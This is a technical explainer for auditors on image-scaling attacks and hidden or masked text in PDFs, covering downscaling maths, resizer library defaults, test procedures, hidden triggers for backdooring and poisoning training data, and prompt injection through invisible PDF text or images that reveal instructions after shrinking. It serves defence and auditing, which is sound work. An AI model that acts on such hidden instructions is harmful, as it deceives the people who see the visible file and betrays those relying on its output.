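# Image-scaling attacks and hidden content in PDFs: how people and programs are shown different things, and how to check

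## How a person and a program come to see different content in one file

Image-scaling attacks and content masking are two ways of preparing a file so that a person and a program get different content from it. Both exploit preprocessing, the conversion of a file into the form that a program or a machine-learning model reads. An image classifier, for instance, shrinks a photograph before labeling it, and an image altered for a scaling attack shows one picture at full size and another after shrinking. A program that matches papers to reviewers extracts only the text from a PDF, and if the PDF has masked content, the extracted text differs from the text displayed on the page.

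Programs usually pass the converted version of a file to one another without anyone looking at it. Liu and Ming (2026) make this point in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* about services that answer questions on uploaded PDFs, where users see the page but ordinarily not the text that the language model received. To check such a system, an auditor has to know where the two versions can begin to differ, and the easiest way to learn that is to follow one image and one PDF through the process.

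### A photograph on its way to a classifier

A phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high contains twelve million pixels, each a dot of colour stored as a few numbers. Most image-recognition networks cannot take an image that large. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, the paper that introduced image-scaling attacks, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined nine popular models and found that each had a fixed input size, from 32 by 32 pixels for LeNet-5 to 299 by 299 for Inception V3 and V4. Several well-known networks take 224 by 224, so software has to reduce the photograph's twelve million pixels to 50,176, about one for every 239 in the original.

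The software does not use all 239 pixels equally. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels. Suppose a nearest-neighbour resizer reduces a row of eight white pixels to two by copying the third and the seventh. If someone paints those two black, a person sees a white row with two specks, but the program receives solid black. In an image the size of the phone photograph, the specks would make up less than half a percent of the picture.

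An image-scaling attack involves three images. The source image is what a person should see, the target image is what the program should receive, and the attack image is the altered file that looks like the source at full size and like the target once the program resizes it. In a demonstration by Xiao and colleagues, the attack image was 672 by 224 pixels and looked like a sheep. The resizing function in Caffe, a framework for building neural networks, reduced it to 224 by 224, and the classifier labelled the result a white wolf.

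Opening the file normally gives the viewer and the program the same grid of pixels, but the program then resizes the picture and the network receives only the resized version. The two views therefore start to differ at the resizing step. Cropping, in pipelines that do it, can also remove things that a person saw, but it can't add anything. Resizing is easy to overlook. Xiao and colleagues found that sample programs for Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch all resized images without the programmer asking for it. Systems with their own cameras may need to resize images too. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models take images of 200 by 66 pixels, and none of the cameras that NVIDIA recommended for them produced that size.

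People may also see a scaled version of a picture. A web browser shrinks a large picture to fit the window, and mainstream browsers have proved vulnerable to the same attack. "What a person sees" therefore has to mean the picture at full size, because a moderator who works from thumbnails may see different content.

### A PDF on its way to a text-matching program

Autobid is an open-source program that helped the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy assign papers to reviewers in 2017 and 2018. *No more Reviewer #2* (Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, 2023) describes how it processes a paper. The program first extracts the text from the uploaded PDF with a tool called pdftotext. It then puts the words in lower case, reduces them to their stems, drops common words such as "the", and counts the rest. A statistical model turns the counts into a mixture of topics, and each reviewer gets a score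 for how closely that mixture resembles their own publications. Every step after extraction uses only the extracted text, while the reviewer who gets the paper opens the PDF and reads the page.

An extractor's output can differ from the page because of how a PDF stores text. Unlike a plain text file, a PDF stores drawing commands that place numeric character codes at given positions. The shapes, called glyphs, come from a font, which is often embedded in the same file. *Obfuscated PDF*, an Oxford web page, follows the letter A through this process. The code for A is 65. A list in the font maps 65 to the symbolic name "A", and a dictionary in the font maps that name to the lines and curves that the viewer draws. The curves stored under the name "A" do not have to look like an A.

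Text extraction starts from the same code. According to Liu and Ming, an extractor first checks the font's ToUnicode table, if there is one, which assigns each code a character in Unicode, the common numbering of the world's letters. Without that table, the extractor infers the character from the glyph's name, and if the font gives no usable name, it treats the raw code as the character. None of these steps uses the drawn shape, so if a font draws code 82 as R but its ToUnicode entry for 82 gives A, a page that displays ROAR yields AOAA. ROAR is the rendered text and AOAA is the extracted text. Deliberately making the two differ is called content masking. A masking font can produce the same mismatch by tying character codes to the wrong glyphs instead.

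The route from file to text has other places where the views can part:

- A stretch of text can carry replacement text, which exists for accessibility and copying. In Liu and Ming's example the page displays SAFE while an extractor that honours the replacement returns FRAUD.
- The file can contain text that a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Slides from the PDF Association (2025), an industry body, list letters with zero opacity, letters of size zero and letters behind something opaque. All of this is hidden text.
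- The drawing commands can come in any order, because each has its own coordinates. A reader goes through a grid of three rows and two columns as A, B, C, D, E, F. An extractor that follows the order in the file may return A, C, E, B, D, F. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) used scrambled order against detectors of AI-written text, which received a jumble from a page that read normally.

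Odd ordering also occurs in harmless files, often because of the software that produced them. A mismatch between page and text is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive.

The separate routes serve search and accessibility, and the PDF standard, ISO 32000, never required them to agree. Liu and Ming argue that the mismatch is neither a defect in the standard nor the fault of any single tool. Extractors also differ in how they fill gaps, so a file can mislead one program and leave another unaffected. An auditor therefore needs to test the same extractor that is used in production.

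### What OCR does instead

Optical character recognition (OCR) identifies letters by their shapes in an image of the page. It would return ROAR for the page above because it never receives the codes, and it would not detect letters that leave no mark on the page. OCR is therefore an obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with remapped glyphs on six platforms that use language models. Most of the platforms that relied on text extraction got the wrong text, while those that used OCR were robust.

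The services attacked in *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) avoided OCR because of its overhead. OCR also makes mistakes, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that layout, font, colour and resolution can all change its output. The same paper warns that an OCR-only detector may miss hidden content in the underlying file, which matters if another part of the system extracts text directly. A detector that inspects only the embedded text may miss whatever an attacker put into the pixels.

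Many deployed systems combine extraction and OCR, and the operator may not know which one handled a given file. Liu and Ming found a commercial web interface where masked content reached the model when the PDF was long but not when it was short. They suggest that the platform may switch to text extraction for longer files. A rendered page is also an image, so if the pipeline shrinks it before recognition, it goes through the same resizing step as the photograph.

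### Who the attacker is and what counts as success

The attacker in this literature is an outsider who supplies a file, such as an author submitting a paper, a job applicant or a user uploading a picture. In Liu and Ming's version, which is typical, the attacker controls only the PDF, has no access to the model or the software around it, and does not write the user's request to the model.

How much an attacker needs to know depends on the attack. For images, according to *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), the attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the size of its output. Keeping these secret gives little protection, because the common libraries offer only a handful of algorithms and an attacker who can submit test images can find the right combination by trial and error. Xiao and colleagues did this against image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu,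 Aliyun and Tencent.

An attacker can use a PDF to get false text into a program with a reasonable guess about how the text extractor works, but may need to know more to steer the program's decision with that text. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider two attackers. One has the trained topic model and the reviewers' archives. The other, more realistic attacker has neither, but can look up the programme committee, collect its members' papers and train stand-in models on them.

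For an image-scaling attack to succeed, Quiring and colleagues require that the attack image shrink to something like the target and be indistinguishable from the source at full size. Without the second requirement, the attacker could simply upload the target. The full-size appearance matters because a moderator, a reviewer or a person assembling training data may look at the file. Xiao and colleagues also describe a weaker attack in which only the target matters and the full-size image may be meaningless. Quiring and colleagues set it aside as easy to detect, which seems right where a person inspects the files but is much less reassuring for a pipeline in which nobody does.

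For documents, Liu and Ming give a definition that an auditor can use. The extracted text should contain no material claim that is absent from the page or contradicts it, and it should omit nothing from the page whose absence would change the outcome. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the summary or the answer, so what is material depends on the task. The definition allows harmless mismatches, such as a lost page number. Liu and Ming apply it separately to the extracted text and to the model's final output. The results can differ, since a program may receive false text and still reach the right decision.

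### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that exploit a weakness in a model and cause it to misjudge the input. An image-scaling attack can succeed even if the model is working perfectly. A person shown the 224-by-224 picture from the sheep example would also say "wolf", so retraining the model is the wrong repair. Quiring and colleagues conclude that even a network fully robust to adversarial examples would remain exposed, because downscaling can produce a flawless picture of the wrong thing.

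A hidden instruction is hidden text addressed to a language model that will read the document, and is a form of indirect prompt injection. Text extraction passes the instruction to the model, but the attack works only if the model follows it. Liu and Ming do not study whether models follow hidden instructions, and plant false but harmless claims instead.

Steganography hides a message for a recipient who knows how to recover it. Xiao and colleagues point out that it usually depends on a private coding scheme, whereas a scaling attack uses the interpolation already built into the victim's software. The victim therefore decodes the hidden content unknowingly, as part of routine processing. Most of what a person sees also never reaches the model after a scaling attack, whereas steganography adds a little secret data to a picture that programs process whole.

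An author who wants a particular reviewer can also change the visible text, by adding references, swapping in synonyms or writing extra sentences full of that reviewer's favourite terms. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested both visible and invisible changes, and the invisible ones allow much larger alterations. But rewording is easier to deny, because an odd synonym can be innocent, while an invisible box of alternative text is hard to explain once someone finds it. Comparing the page with the extracted text won't reveal rewording, since the two still match.

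### From PDF Mirage to language models

Markwood and colleagues presented *PDF Mirage* in August 2017, with attacks on reviewer assignment, plagiarism detection and search engines. Xiao and colleagues' paper on image scaling followed in August 2019. PDFPhantom, from the same year, also dealt with PDFs and the way conferences handle submitted papers. Quiring and colleagues explained in 2020 why the scaling attack works. In *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a version of the 2017 document attacks extended to Google's index, QR codes and barcodes.

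Language models then gave attackers more to gain from false text. Such text can only shift the word counts in a topic model, but a language model may act on what it says. The PDF Association's slides give the example of an automatically screened job application that contains an invisible request for a recommendation. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an instruction that appears on the page as something harmless, such as a copyright notice, because the font maps its characters to other shapes. Models that accept images also reintroduce the resizing step, since an image can contain words that become legible only after shrinking.

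In the broadest measurement for PDFs, from June 2026, Liu and Ming built 25 constructions in which the visible page and the extracted text can differ, and tested them on seven commercial language-model services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of them, and the worst to 21. The same model could be vulnerable to different constructions depending on whether the PDF was submitted through the official programming interface, a cloud provider or the web chat.

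## Testing whether an image resizer can be exploited

An image-scaling attack can work even when the resizing code has no bugs. The resizer applies the same simple arithmetic to every picture, so an attacker can work backwards from the output they want to the pixels that produce it. An auditor can, without an attack image, use that arithmetic to find out which pixels a resizer ignores.

### Downscaling as matrix multiplication

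A greyscale image is a grid of numbers from 0 for black to 255 for white. (A colour image has three such grids, and the attack handles each one separately.) Every pixel of the downscaled image is a weighted sum of original pixels. The weights depend on the scaling method and on the two image sizes, but not on the picture. Common libraries shrink the width first and then the height, so the whole operation comes down to two multiplications:

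$$D = L \cdot S \cdot R$$

Here $S$ is the original grid, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $D$ is the output, with $m'$ rows and $n'$ columns. The $m' \times m$ matrix $L$ reduces the height by mixing rows, and the $n \times n'$ matrix $R$ reduces the width by mixing columns. Anyone who knows the method and the sizes can compute both matrices once and reuse them for every image.

Resizing a single row of pixels requires only $R$. Suppose a resizer shrinks a row of eight pixels, all with the value 200, to two. The resizer can use pixels 1 to 4 to compute the first output and pixels 5 to 8 to compute the second. An attacker wants to lower the first output from 200 to 50.

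| Method | Weights on pixels 1 to 4 | Fewest pixels to change | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Bilinear, two pixels wide | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 2 | 300 |
| Averaging all four | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 3 | 600 |

In the earlier example of nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker can control the whole output by changing only pixels 3 and 7. Averaging is much harder to exploit because the attacker must lower the sum of the four averaged pixels from 800 to 200. They can darken all four pixels to 50 or turn three of them black, but either way a person looking at the row sees something dark.

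The gap between nearest-neighbour scaling and averaging widens in two dimensions. At a scaling ratio of 4 in each direction, each output pixel corresponds to 16 original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling still requires a total change of 150 across those pixels, while averaging requires 2,400. Averaging also forces the mean brightness of every block in the attack image to match the target. Someone who steps back from the screen may therefore see the target, because the eye does roughly the same averaging at a distance.

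### The attack as an optimisation problem

Many different large images shrink to the same small one. Xiao and colleagues look for the one closest to the source image. If $\Delta$ is the grid of changes to the source $S$, and $T$ is the target, the problem is:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert L(S+\Delta)R - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

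The optimisation minimises the sum of the squared changes, which penalises one large change more than several small ones. The first constraint keeps every pixel of the output within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The second keeps every value of the attack image within the range an image file can store.

Xiao and colleagues set the permitted error at 1% of the maximum value, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Quiring and colleagues started at 1 level and raised the limit to as much as 50 when the solver found no solution, because a single row or column sometimes needs a higher limit than the rest. An error of 50 levels is large, but the classifier may still recognise the target.

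This optimisation problem is easy. The constraints are linear and the objective is bowl-shaped, so there is one best answer, which standard software can find. Because the libraries resize in one direction at a time, the problem can also be split into many small ones, one for each column and then one for each row, though this loses a little precision. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier because it isn't part of the formula.

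An attack can still fail because pixel values are limited. Xiao and colleagues give a fully white source image and a fully black target as the worst case. The solver may find no solution, and if it finds one, a person is likely to notice dark dots on the white.

### Why so few pixels matter

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the scaling ratio, $\beta$, and the width of the kernel, $\sigma$, measured in original pixels. To compute a row of output, the resizer places the kernel on the original row, takes the weighted sum of the pixels under it, moves along by $\beta$ pixels and repeats. If $\beta$ is greater than $\sigma$, the kernel skips some pixels, and they have no effect on the output.

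For an image, the share $r$ of pixels that the resizer reads has an upper limit:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

The subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. If the formula gives a value greater than 1, the kernels overlap and the resizer uses some pixels more than once. The table below applies the formula to square images, using the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library.

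| Method | Kernel width | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Bilinear | 2 | all | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bicubic | 4 | all | all | 25% | 6.25% |
| Lanczos | 8 | all | all | all | 25% |
| Area averaging | equal to the ratio | all | all | all | all |

Doubling the scaling ratio cuts the share of pixels the resizer reads to a quarter. Whoever supplies the file chooses its size, so a service that accepts larger uploads lets an attacker include more pixels that the resizer never reads. When software shrinks the phone photograph described earlier to 224 by 224 pixels, a bilinear kernel of width 2 reads at most 1.7% of the picture.

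The figures overstate how hard the attack is for the wider kernels. Pixels near the edge of a kernel have little weight, so an attacker who controls the pixels near the centre controls most of the output.

The underlying fault is known in signal processing as aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into coarse ones that were never in the picture. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples can represent a signal faithfully only if there are at least two of them for each cycle of its finest pattern. In an image, the signal is the brightness along a row of pixels, so a resizer that keeps one pixel in four can represent only patterns whose cycle is at least eight pixels long. Suppose a row alternates between white and black, starting with white. A person sees a fine grey texture, but a resizer that copies the third and seventh pixels returns solid white.

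The usual remedy is antialiasing, which means blurring the image before sampling it to remove detail too fine for the smaller version. The blur has to widen as the reduction ratio grows, but a kernel with a fixed width of two pixels blurs by the same small amount whether the image shrinks to half its size or to a twentieth. Quiring and colleagues call the attack targeted aliasing because the attacker puts a fine pattern exactly where the samples fall and so chooses the false coarse picture that results.

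They also tested with 36 people whether the theory predicts what a person notices. Participants looked at attack images and picked what they could see from three options: the source, the hidden target and something unrelated. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the target in most images once the ratio exceeded 5. For the bilinear and bicubic methods of Pillow, an image library for Python, they always spotted it.

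Pillow differs because its kernels widen with the ratio and overlap. Xiao and colleagues report that when it shrinks four pixels to two with the bilinear method, the weights are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 for the first output and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second. An attacker who changes the second pixel to suit the first output also shifts the second output, and has to compensate elsewhere. The attacker can usually still find a solution. In Quiring and colleagues' tests of Pillow's bilinear method, the downscaled image was classified as the target in 87% of cases, but the changes were too large to hide.

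### Ratios that weaken a resizer further

The kernel width in the table is a ceiling, and at certain ratios a resizer reads fewer pixels than the name of its method implies. In an appendix, Quiring and colleagues show how this happens in OpenCV, which centres the kernel for output pixel $p$, counting from zero, at

$$g(p) = (p + 0.5)\,\beta - 0.5$$

If the ratio is 3, the centres fall at 1, 4, 7 and so on, exactly on original pixels. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all have a weight of one at the centre and zero at all other whole-number distances, so each output pixel copies a single original pixel, as in nearest-neighbour scaling. In OpenCV this happens at every odd whole-number ratio. In TensorFlow 1.14, which used $g(p) = p\,\beta$, it happened at every whole-number ratio.

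An attacker who controls the size of the upload can choose such a ratio. For a network that takes 224 by 224 pixels, a square image 1,568 pixels wide gives a ratio of 7. OpenCV's bilinear method then reads one pixel in 49, rather than the four in 49 that the formula allows.

Xiao and colleagues' sheep image fits this case, since it shrank to a third of its width and kept its height. By the formula above, OpenCV's bilinear method would have copied every third column and ignored the rest, which may help explain why the attack worked with a ratio as low as 3 in only one direction.

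### Library defaults, past and present

The 2019 and 2020 papers tested software that is now several versions old, and they defined a successful attack differently. Xiao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it met the error limit and deceived the application. By that standard, the default methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were all vulnerable. They did not verify Lanczos or area scaling, which they considered rarely used, and they warned that an algorithm was not necessarily safe just because their automatic method failed against it. Quiring and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which a visible attack fails, and so reached a more favourable verdict on most of Pillow.

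Researchers read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. OpenCV and TensorFlow used bilinear scaling by default, with a kernel width fixed at 2. Pillow widened its kernels for every method except nearest neighbour, which was the default when a programmer called Pillow directly. PyTorch, another neural network framework, avoided this problem by calling Pillow with the bilinear method.

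In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) likewise found TensorFlow and OpenCV vulnerable by default, and reported that scikit-image, another Python library, applied antialiasing by default. He attributed Pillow's resistance to the attack to its shrinking images in several steps. Quiring and colleagues' reading of the source code points to Pillow's wider kernel instead. Pillow's documentation supports their explanation, describing bilinear resizing as interpolation over all pixels that may contribute to the output value.

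An ordinary line of code can determine whether the attack works. The *Machine Learning Attack Series* on the security blog Embrace The Red describes a test from the same year against the author's own image classifier, Husky AI. OpenCV's default resizing method turned the test image into a husky at 128 by 128 pixels. The deployed system resisted the attack only because the author had earlier switched from OpenCV to Pillow for an unrelated reason.

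According to the version 5.0 documentation, *Geometric Image Transformations*, OpenCV's resize function still uses bilinear interpolation by default and has no antialiasing option. The page recommends the area method for shrinking images because the result generally looks best, so a programmer who is satisfied with how the images look has no reason to suspect a security problem.

As of July 2024, TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* defaults to bilinear scaling with antialiasing off. When a programmer turns antialiasing on, TensorFlow scales the kernel to match how much the image is shrunk. Keras, a simpler interface for building neural networks, relied on Pillow in 2020. The resize operation in Keras 3 also defaults to bilinear scaling without antialiasing, according to R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*.

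| Library | Findings from 2019 and 2020 | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear by default, fixed width of 2 | Version 5.0: bilinear by default, no antialiasing option |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear by default, fixed width of 2 | Bilinear by default, antialiasing off (2024) |
| Keras | Used Pillow | Keras 3: bilinear by default, antialiasing off |
| Pillow | Nearest neighbour by default in version 6.0; other methods widen with the ratio | Bilinear and bicubic resizing use all contributing pixels; nearest neighbour ignores all but one |
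| torchvision | Bilinear through Pillow; an OpenCV variant was vulnerable | Check the installed version |

Earlier findings about torchvision, PyTorch's image package, don't establish what a 2026 installation does. In the 2020 findings, the package passed its images to Pillow, and Lohn already knew of an alternative version that used OpenCV for speed. An auditor should read the resize function's signature in the installed version and then test it with the same kind of image object that production uses, because a wrapper can send different kinds to different code.

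With Pillow, too, it is safer to name the scaling method in the call. Quiring and colleagues recorded nearest neighbour as the default when Pillow is called directly, while the Husky AI blog post reported that Pillow's default was safe. The two reports need not conflict, since the blog post gives neither a version number nor a filter, but they show that knowing a program uses Pillow is not enough to tell whether it can be exploited.

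### Finding every resize call

An audit starts with a list of the places where an image changes size between upload and model. Searching the code for "resize" won't find them all. The sample programs that Xiao and colleagues reprint use four different function names for this step, including "scale" in Torch. Caffe's sample calls OpenCV without naming a scaling method, so a search for "bilinear" would miss it even though it uses bilinear scaling.

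Operations other than resizing can also shrink an image. OpenCV's functions for correcting lens distortion and for remapping an image also take samples from it, and the remapping function does not support the area method. Pillow's assurance that it uses all contributing pixels covers only resizing. For other transformations, its bilinear method uses a patch of two by two pixels. A library that passes the resize test may therefore still be vulnerable when a single operation both straightens and shrinks a scanned page.

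For each call, the auditor should record:

- the library and the version running in production
- the scaling method and the antialiasing setting, including any that come from defaults
- the largest and smallest input that the service accepts, which fix the range of scaling ratios
- the size of the output from that call.

The resizer's output size can differ from the model's input size. A PyTorch sample program in Xiao and colleagues' appendix resizes images to 256 pixels and then crops them to 224. Testing the resizer at 224 would use a scaling ratio that never occurs in that pipeline.

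Systems with several models need an entry for each model. Lohn made a single file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 pixels and a boat at 224 by 224. Two classifiers with those input sizes would label the file differently, and neither label would match what a person sees at full size. Checking with a second model helps against a simpler attack aimed at one size, but only if the attacker hasn't planned for that check.

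If an image goes through two resizers in a row, their matrices multiply, so the chain behaves like one resizer apart from rounding. The auditor should test the whole chain, because even a well-designed second resizer can't restore pixels that the first one skipped.

### Measuring which pixels a resizer reads

Lohn's test is simple enough to run on almost any system. He took a black image of 100 by 100 pixels, turned on one pixel at a time, shrank the image to 5 by 5 and measured the brightness of one output pixel. With TensorFlow's antialiasing off, only four of the 10,000 positions had any effect, and each contributed a quarter of its brightness. With antialiasing on, each pixel in a much wider patch had a small effect.

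Xiao and colleagues describe a quicker way to recover the two matrices when the source code is hard to follow. They take a square image that is black except for a white diagonal and shrink it in one direction only. Each white pixel stands for one row or column of the original, so dividing the output by the maximum brightness gives the first matrix of weights. Repeating this in the other direction gives the second.

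TensorFlow's reference page happens to contain a small example of this. It resizes a diagonal of five ones from five rows to three. The resulting weights, rounded, are:

| Output row | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The middle output depends on row 3 alone, so whoever controls that row controls the output completely. A simple count of the rows used would miss this, because every original row has some weight. The weights also show that TensorFlow has changed since version 1.14. Under the formula that Quiring and colleagues recorded for that version, the first output would have been an exact copy of row 1. The new weights match OpenCV's formula, which suggests that the resizer now behaves like nearest neighbour only at odd ratios.

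The sum of the squared weights for one output pixel reflects both how many weights there are and how concentrated they are. If neighbouring outputs share no pixels and no value hits 0 or 255, it follows from the optimisation problem that the smallest possible total of squared changes is the square of the desired shift divided by the sum of squared weights. At a ratio of 8 in both directions, that sum is 1 for nearest neighbour, ¼ for OpenCV's bilinear method and 1/64 for area averaging. Moving one output pixel by 150 levels then requires a total of at least 22,500, 90,000 and 1,440,000 respectively. A sum close to 1 suggests that the resizer is easy to exploit, whatever its method is called.

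In an ordinary eight-bit image, a single white pixel under area averaging adds less than half a brightness level once the scaling ratio passes about 22, and rounding removes it. The best resizer then appears to use none of the pixels. Moving a white line one pixel wide across the image avoids this because the line loses brightness in only one direction. This also works when a wrapper fixes both output dimensions and the diagonal method isn't available. Bicubic and Lanczos kernels have some negative weights, whose effect is lost on a black background, so a mid-grey background is better for them.

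Striped test images can make a vulnerable resizer look safe. When OpenCV's bilinear method shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8, it averages only two neighbouring pixels along each axis and ignores 15 of every 16 pixels in the image. If the stripes are one pixel wide, it still averages a black pixel with a white one and returns grey, just as a resizer that used every pixel would.

The test should cover the largest ratio that the service permits and at least one odd whole number, such as 7 or 9. Testing at a ratio of 2 reveals little, because even a narrow bilinear kernel can read every pixel at that ratio. Quiring and colleagues give no universal cut-off for what share of unread pixels is dangerous. In their example, a hidden cat went unnoticed when the resizer read one pixel in 16 but became visible when it read four in 16. That example uses only one pair of images, and an attacker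 can look for a pair that works better. Where strangers choose both the picture and its size, any resizing call that leaves pixels unread at a permitted ratio should be fixed, starting with the calls that read the smallest share.

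## Working out what an attacked image can do in a given system

A resizer that leaves pixels unread is a weakness. To estimate how much harm an attacker can do with it, an auditor needs to know who relies on the full-size image and what the system does with the model's answer.

### A classifier in use

Xiao and colleagues attacked sample classifiers built on Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, assuming that the attacker knew the input size and the scaling method. This assumption is often realistic, because anyone who learns that an application runs the GoogleNet model on Caffe can infer an input of 224 by 224 pixels and guess that it is scaled with OpenCV's bilinear method. The tests used the same sheep and wolf images in every framework, so they show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds.

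Commercial services don't disclose their input size or scaling method. To find them, Xiao and colleagues made white probe images that each hid pictures of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal would appear only under one combination of size and method, so if a service returned the label "zebra", it probably used the zebra's combination. They tested every size from 201 to 300 pixels with three methods from each of two libraries, for a total of 600 combinations. With four combinations per image, this took 150 queries and a few minutes.

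For the main test, they collected 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals. They cropped each to 800 by 600 pixels and hid the same picture of a sheep in it.

| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method | Response to the 935 attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 by 227 | OpenCV bilinear | Tagged over 60% as sheep with confidence above 0.9 |
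| Baidu | 256 by 256 | OpenCV bicubic | Ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all |
| Aliyun | 224 by 224 | OpenCV bilinear | Ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all |
| Tencent | 224 by 224 | OpenCV bilinear | Ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all |

These figures cover only the services' answers. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the sheep, and the image sizes suggest that many would. Shrinking an image from 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224 gives scaling ratios of about 3.6 and 2.7. In Quiring and colleagues' user study, a hidden picture usually needed a ratio of at least 5 to escape notice. If Baidu did use a bicubic kernel, it read every pixel, which makes hiding a picture even harder. An attacker can get a higher ratio by uploading an image with larger pixel dimensions.

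The researchers reported the problem to all four companies. When the paper appeared in 2019, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed it and were working on a fix, and Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. The services may have changed their preprocessing since.

Xiao and colleagues displayed the sheep image at 224 by 224 pixels in Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Safari, and concluded that browsers were vulnerable too. They suggest that a scanned contract could show different terms to two parties who use different browsers. The attacker would have to predict both the browser and the display size, and either party could uncover the fraud by opening the file at full size.

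Other processing before the resizer can spoil an attack. Cropping usually changes the image's proportions, so the resizer samples different pixels than the attacker prepared. Blurring mixes the prepared pixels with their neighbours, and rotation by an arbitrary angle moves them, though mirroring may have no effect. An attacker who knows about such a step can often compensate for it, so an operator shouldn't rely on it for protection.

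A successful attack on a classifier produces one wrong label, and the damage depends on how the system uses that label. In a photo-sorting program, a picture ends up in the wrong folder. In content moderation, the attacker can use a forbidden picture as the source and a harmless one as the target. The filter then approves the file because it checks the harmless picture, but users see the forbidden one at full size. If the service publishes only the downscaled copy that the filter checked, users see the harmless picture too.

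### Images collected for training

An attack on training data can do more lasting damage, because the model learns from the altered images. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used downscaling to hide two known attacks, backdooring and poisoning, from people who inspect the training set.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a class of their choice. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class and then assigns the class to almost any picture containing the trigger. Someone who checks the training images can normally see the trigger, but a scaling attack makes it appear only in the downscaled copies that the network receives. The false labels remain visible, so someone who compares labels with pictures can still find, for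 example, a dog labeled "cat".

Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by leaving the labels correct. The attacker chooses one picture, $Z$, that the finished model should misclassify. If $Z$ is a dog that should pass for a cat, they blend a faint copy of it into various training pictures $X$ of cats:

$$X' = \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)X$$

Quiring and Rieck set $\alpha$ to 0.3. Where the cat picture has a brightness of 200 and the dog picture 50, the blend has 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. Without a scaling attack, the dog is faintly visible across the whole picture. If the resizer copies only one pixel in 64, the attacker can change that pixel from 200 to 155 and leave the other 63 unchanged. A black trigger would require a change from 200 to 0, leaving more conspicuous specks. The results fit this arithmetic. The hidden trigger left unusual noise that a quick check could miss, while the hidden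 overlay was not noticeable even on closer inspection.

Quiring and Rieck used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a simple network that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. They enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 to leave room for a scaling attack, and let TensorFlow 1.13 shrink them again with its bilinear method. They then put a black square in the lower-left corner of some training images. With the square in 5% of the training data, they had almost complete control over how the network classified test images that contained it, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate.

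In a test of clean-label poisoning on 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes, the attack succeeded more often as the number of altered images increased. Concealing the overlay reduced the success rate only slightly.

The set-up favoured the attacker. TensorFlow's bilinear method at the time copied single pixels when the scaling ratio was exactly 8. A training program that crops images at random before resizing them would probably destroy much of the hidden content. Quiring and Rieck also left out defences that look for poisoned data after downscaling.

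An employee with access to the training data could easily find out the scaling method and the input size. A contractor who trains the model would choose both and could alter the training data freely. The contractor would therefore need a scaling attack only later, to hide the trigger in pictures submitted to the finished model. Someone who plants pictures in a public dataset has to guess the method and size, and the hidden content appears only for developers whose resizing matches the guess. Xiao and colleagues warned about public datasets in 2019 but had no evidence that anyone had poisoned one this way.

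A backdoor does nothing until someone presents the trigger, and clean-label poisoning affects mainly the one picture the attacker chose. But repairing the resizer after training does not remove what the model has learned. If the trigger is a physical mark, such as a sticker on a road sign, the attacker needs the scaling attack only during training and can later trigger the backdoor with an ordinary photograph.

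### An assistant that reads images

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and can read words in the images. If it can also use tools, text that appears only after downscaling can lead it to take actions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks of this kind on several deployed assistants.

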